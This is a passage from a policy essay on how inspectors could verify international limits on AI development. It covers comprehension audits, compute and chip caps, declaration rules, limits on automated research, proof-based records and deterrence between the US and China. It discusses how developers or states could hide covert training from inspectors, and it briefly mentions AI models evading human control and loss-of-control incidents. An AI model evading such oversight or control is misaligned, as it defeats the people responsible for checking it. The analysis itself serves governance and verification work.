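None of these evaluators has the task of certifying a run's purpose. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed came closest, and it shows why internal documents are worth reading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the private version learned how uncertain the company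 was about whether the speedup had reached a factor of 2.

### Testing whether people understand the research

Resident evaluators could also run the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which researchers have to explain work that AI helped them do. Each audit examines one "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. The auditors choose it partly at random and partly by looking for signs of weak human review, then study its code, results and history before notifying the team.

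The team then has to attend a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice. Its members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, the implementation and the reasons for their decisions, and have a good grasp of the findings. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers often can't. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, and members must say if an answer draws on something they learned later.

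A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the developer must pause release of any system that depends on the team's contribution, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90. A laboratory that had handed over one small but crucial part of its research could therefore pass a modest programme of random audits.

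No frontier laboratory has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues have indirect evidence that human attention is thinning, from code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Regular contributors' code output nearly tripled over the same period, so reviewers may have written roughly as many comments as before, spread over much more code. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of frontier companies.

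An audit would help to test purpose by separating assisted from autonomous research, but it would measure researchers' understanding of an experiment, not their control over it. A researcher who had no say in the experiment could pass after reading an agent's clear explanation, while a careless team that made every decision itself could fail. The most useful questions for an inspector to ask would be why the team chose one experiment over another and what would have made it stop.

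If staff could not answer those questions in 80% of bids and at 10% of commercial developers, a failure to answer would raise the probability of a bid from 5% to 30%. These figures are illustrative, and the 10% would rise if companies kept delegating more decisions to agents. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that covert research can escape the audits. They expect the need for large amounts of tracked computing to limit it. This safeguard works better against secret frontier runs than against the small experiments behind many new methods.

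### Who would do the inspecting?

Auditors would have to understand the research as well as the people they question do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in industry than AI inspectors would have, because the companies under inspection would want to hire the AI inspectors.

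Governments could afford to match these salaries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, and 100 AI inspectors on industry pay would cost $50–300 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year on average. Persuading an international civil service to pay an inspector more than its director would be harder than finding the money.

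Money from the companies also creates a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies, but uses their models for free.

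Inspectors also need time to learn how a laboratory works, and they can lose their independence if they stay too long. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a loss of expertise. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors between teams instead. Neither arrangement would stop an inspector from being lenient with a company that might later offer them a job, so an agreement would probably also need a waiting period before inspectors could join the industry.

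### When a state directs the concealment

Most of these methods work much better against a company that broadly obeys the law. Its managers need candid internal documents to run the business, its employees can resign and talk to a regulator, and its executives can go to prison for signing false statements. Such a company might still hide a bid, but it would have to keep it secret from many people with good reasons to reveal it.

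A state that directed the concealment could remove most of those reasons. It could choose staff for their loyalty, forbid them to travel and prosecute anyone who talked. It could order officials to sign false statements and promise never to charge them. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct by the inspectors, but then a witness would testify in front of the government that ordered the violation. If nobody could collect penalties from the state to fund a reward, other governments would have to pay it.

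Failures of registered plans and comprehension audits would be harder to notice, because the state could offer a real commercial laboratory for inspection, with honest plans and well-informed researchers, and run the covert project elsewhere. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and national intelligence would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants and look for unexplained hiring or chip rentals. They could also learn a project's purpose from leaders who would never speak to an inspector.

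In arms control treaties from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement of 1972 to New START in 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites. These systems were well suited to counting missile silos. They could also find a large data center, but satellite pictures could not show whether its owners planned to remove people from the research.

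Baker and colleagues are less confident than Scher about human sources and call the effectiveness of intelligence work unclear. Intelligence findings are also hard for third parties to verify. A government that learned of a bid from someone inside the rival's programme might have to choose between proving its accusation and protecting its source.

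## Rules that can be checked in place of purpose

Governments would need secret sources less if an agreement banned something that inspectors could measure. Police enforcing a speed limit, for example, don't have to show why a driver was speeding. But a measurable rule never matches the danger exactly, so it stops some harmless work and permits some harmful work.

| Rule | What inspectors measure | Harmless work it catches | Dangerous work it misses |
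|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Operations in each run | Large commercial models | Better methods; new uses of existing models |
| Limit on unmonitored clusters | Chips in one place | University and start-up clusters | Small experiments; hidden sites |
| Ban on some kinds of research | Code, documents and what staff report | Work on making AI cheaper | Research by a few loyal people or their agents |
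| Declaration without a cap | Whether reports are true and complete | None, apart from the paperwork | Anything a developer reports truthfully and continues |
| Threshold for automated research | AI's share of the research, or its effect on the pace | Automation that people still control | Automation at undeclared sites |
| Waiting period for new models | When training ended and what the model did next | Routine debugging with the new model | Everything after the wait |
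| Ceiling on capability | Test scores | Strong commercial models | Abilities the tests fail to bring out |

### A ban on large training runs

The strictest of these proposals is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. The coalition would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website uses the same thresholds.

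At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $2 an hour, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours and costs $1.4 million, so the ban would stop a lot of ordinary business. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about $5\times10^{24}$. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that too high a limit could be disastrous.

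The cap would become less effective as methods improved, and Scher and colleagues accept that models at the limit may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Letting people keep using existing AI is also a larger concession now than when they wrote, because existing AI now includes models that lead a quarter of the research at one company.

A second limit covers the chips themselves. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A department with three ordinary eight-chip servers would have to move them. A cluster of exactly 16 would be legal, and at 40% of peak speed it could perform

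$$16\times10^{15}\times0.4=6.4\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

A cluster at the size limit would need five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the limit supports the ban on the largest runs well. But the same cluster would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days with no inspector present. For runs of that size, the coalition would depend on the owner to ask for approval. A run of $10^{21}$ FLOP, enough to develop many past innovations in pre-training, would take less than two days and need no approval.

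Hidden clusters are the larger gap. Governments would look for them by combining chip sales records, power data, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, treats facilities of 10,000 H100 equivalents as detectable, but acknowledges that this figure rests on a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest detectable size. A facility of that size could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in three days, and one a tenth as large would need a month. For the ban to hold, governments would therefore have to detect facilities with well under 10,000 chips.

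Since better algorithms could undo all of these limits, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including improvements to training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. An obvious example of the second kind is a method for training one large model across many tiny clusters, which would defeat the limit of 16 chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce these restrictions.

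Inspectors enforcing a ban defined by topic don't have to ask about motives, but the ban applies to everyone who works on the topic. An engineer who makes a model run on less computing power may be trying to fit it on a phone, and the same discovery would let a laboratory run more research agents. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to be narrow, but the narrower they are, the more often inspectors will have to decide whether an experiment is covered.

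### Declaration and warning without a cap

Governments could instead require developers to report what they are doing without restricting it. This would be much easier to accept because it would not stop any harmless runs. The UN policy brief *verification of frontier ai* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives that require developers to report on their systems, but adds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

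Two bills in the US Congress would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report if an internal model showed, "when unprompted", that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Read literally, that requirement would not apply when a developer tells its models to take over the research, which is the case that rival states fear most.

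The equivalent between governments is an exchange of warnings. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they share limited information about emerging threats and about the best ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. This could help both countries recognise a dangerous model of their own, but it would not let either check the other's training.

Declarations are still useful to an inspector, because a false one is evidence. An inspector can establish that a developer left a run out of its declaration without knowing what the run was for. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of developers making a bid in a serious false declaration, and 3% of commercial developers, some of whom were protecting trade secrets. The likelihood ratio is 10, so catching a false declaration would raise the probability of a bid from 5% to 34%, enough to justify a closer look. But a developer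 whose declarations were all true could carry on with its bid, because the rules would not forbid it.

### Limits on automated research

The plan by Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, addresses the danger more directly than a cap on computing, because its thresholds for moving resources into safer work apply to automated research itself. They want any intervention to target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, to have few downsides if the danger proves unreal, and to avoid penalising the more cautious laboratories.

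Those criteria would exempt most commercial runs, but the thresholds would be hard to apply. It is difficult to measure how much AI has accelerated a company's research, which would be the natural threshold. Even with months of inside access, METR could not establish whether Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. A threshold based on AI's share of the research would cover companies whose researchers delegate a great deal but still make the important decisions.

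Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their research, but they oppose requiring this by law and would mandate public disclosure only for risk management. A government would then often rely on a company to volunteer evidence that it had crossed a threshold. That might work for the company's own government, but a rival state would have little reason to believe the figures.

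Inspectors would also have to check that the resources had moved. Anthropic recently tried something similar voluntarily. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language report, says the company postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other staff. Smaller internal research continued, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects it to make up for part of the delay. An outsider could confirm the postponement from the chips' activity and the transfers from staff records. It would be harder to confirm that the transferred engineers had stopped doing work that also improves capabilities.

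Amodei has also proposed a rule based on time. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November he urged Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones. UA.News adds that the regulator could extend the wait, that safety work would get limited exemptions, and that Anthropic has its own 14-day bar. Inspectors would need to know when training ended and whether the new weights had since run on research tasks, but not why the company trained the model.

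This rule would delay an intelligence recursion but not prevent one, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. With a 75-day wait, the models doing a developer's research would always be at least 75 days out of date. That is a lag of about three points on Anthropic's index at the earlier rate of progress, 15.7 points a year. A developer could evade the rule by declaring that training had not finished and using a late checkpoint, so the wait would have to cover checkpoints too.

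OpenAI's leaders replied on the same day with a proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving up each level. According to UA.News, OpenAI wants to track progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L/n}$$

$L$ is the model's total loss on a passage and $n$ is the number of tokens in the passage. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The tokenizer alone can change the result substantially. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage, the one that divides it into 500 tokens has a perplexity of 7.4 and the one that divides it into 400 has a perplexity of 12.2.

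A regulator could correct for this by measuring loss per character. But perplexity mainly reflects what a model learns in pre-training, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without improving its text prediction. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a harmless model that predicts text well and miss one trained heavily on research tasks. OpenAI has not said what governments should do if a company breaks the limit.

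### Turning goals into checkable claims

All these rules depend on translating a political aim into a statement that someone can test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, examines this step. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

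For example, no instrument can measure the aim of keeping people in charge of AI research, but it could be turned into checkable claims, such as the illustrative ones below. Each claim is matched to whichever of the three approaches has methods that would suit it.

| Claim | How a verifier might check it | How it could be true while the aim fails |
|---|---|---|
| A named person approved every large training job last month | Oversight: auditors compare the job logs with interviews | People approve jobs they do not understand |
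| The research agents used only the model that evaluators tested | Proof: a cryptographic record identifies the weights | The tested model is already able to run the research |
| No run on this cluster exceeded $10^{22}$ FLOP | Infrastructure: meters and network taps measure the work | The decisive experiments are smaller |

An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, points out that the United States and China could use proof-based methods to verify a treaty without revealing their secrets, which makes these methods attractive to rivals. The two governments might agree on a program that counts large training jobs that lack human approval. The inspected side would run it on its own logs and disclose only the number.

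Some Chinese researchers also favour this approach. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and that others can hold these records too. The records could show how much of the research was being done by agents, which is more relevant to a bid than anything in the training code.

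However, a proof about a log covers only the jobs recorded in it. If the developer ran an unapproved job on machines that kept no record, the agreed program would run correctly and still count zero unapproved jobs. The infrastructure has to show that the records cover all the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists some possible hardware for this, including tamper-proof enclosures around AI chips and small chips that monitor memory traffic. People would still have to inspect the enclosures, which is one reason to use the three approaches together.

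Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. They expect practical arrangements to need more research and testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. Because both countries would also have to trust the equipment, Shih and colleagues discuss how the two might advance research that each could rely on.

### What a state does with an ambiguous finding

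Checking even a well-drafted claim will sometimes produce an unclear result, and verification research has concentrated on finding violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the question of which responses would be proportionate to future work, and *How to Catch a GPU* also stops at detection. Under MAIM, where states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, deciding how to respond is the most dangerous part.

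Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that false alarms and missed threats would both undermine MAIM. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and starts a conflict by sabotaging it. In his example of a missed threat, American intelligence overlooks a powerful new architecture, and China gets superintelligence first.

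He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centers are poor indicators of progress, since new algorithms or better use of data may matter as much. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it. Agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, some with several sites. And spying could escalate the conflict, because an agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it. Each government might then fear that the other was about to attack and decide to strike first.

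The size of the stakes makes false alarms especially hard to avoid. Let $D$ be the harm a state expects if nobody stops a real bid, $s$ the chance that sabotage would stop it, and $A$ the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. If the state has to decide at once, attacking looks better than doing nothing when the probability $p$ of a bid satisfies

$$p>\frac{A}{sD}$$

With an 80% chance that sabotage works:

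| Harm from a bid, relative to the cost of attacking | Probability of a bid that would justify an attack |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 62.5% |
| 10 times | 12.5% |
| 100 times | 1.25% |

A government in the last row would attack at the 5% starting probability used in these examples, before an inspector had found anything. To hold off, it would need evidence that lowered the probability below 1.25%, which means a clean inspection would have to be more than four times as likely for a commercial run as for a bid. This standard is demanding because a developer making a bid would do its best to pass.

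The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which is valuable if inspectors can get that information quickly. An agreement could require an explanation first, then a surprise visit, then a pause in the run. A pause would cost much less than sabotage. If a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occupied 3,200 chips at $2 an hour each, stopping it for a week would waste about $1.1 million, and training could resume from the last checkpoint. Inspectors would learn more from a refusal to pause than from most of what they could find in the files. Scher and colleagues also envisage steps short of force, such as sanctions and visa bans, although their coalition would disrupt a project if necessary. Arnold's objection still applies if a recursion takes only days, since the suspected state could use the delay to finish.

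Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics of MAIM that imprecise red lines can still deter, and that greater transparency would sharpen them. A vague line may keep a cautious government from going near it. For deterrence to work, though, the suspected state must also know what it could stop doing to avoid an attack, and the other state must be able to see that it has stopped. Transparency helps with both, because a government that can see its rival's research can object to a particular activity. But the rival will want to know what the inspectors are looking for before it lets them in, so the two states need at least a rough line before they can have transparency.

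Arnold wants states to track algorithms, architectures and data as well as chips, and to set clear thresholds for action. Clear thresholds would reduce misunderstandings. But tracking methods and data would reveal more about a rival's progress than its purpose, because they are among any laboratory's most closely guarded secrets and look much the same in commercial runs as in others.

A numerical rule makes an ambiguous finding easier to handle, because states can agree in advance on how much error to tolerate. Suppose the limit is $10^{24}$ FLOP and inspectors can estimate the size of a run with a standard error of 20%. If they flagged every estimate above the limit, they would flag a legal run of $0.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP 29% of the time. If they flagged only estimates above $1.5\times10^{24}$, they would almost never flag that run, and they would still catch 89% of runs of $2\times10^{24}$.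 States have no comparable way to set a margin of error for purpose.

### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but announced no limits on its development. In September they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who doubted whether the text defined an "incident".

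The topics for November also fell well short of inspection. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media article by 玉渊谭天, listed common categories of risk, rules for reporting incidents such as a loss of control over a model, and a wider international framework. Testing before release is the closest of these to examining a training run, but sharing test methods does not give either side access to the other's models.

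Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

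The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No results appear to have become public by 4 December. None of the published agreements or reported agendas mentions inspecting training.

Neither side seems close to accepting a cap. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* (in Turkish) reports that Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong in early December rejected the American companies' calls to slow down. One adviser, Gong Ke, preferred safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Another, Gao Wen, wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Incident reports would fit the channel the two governments have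 agreed to set up. Gao's restriction would require inspectors to test what a system can do, but not to determine why its developer built it.
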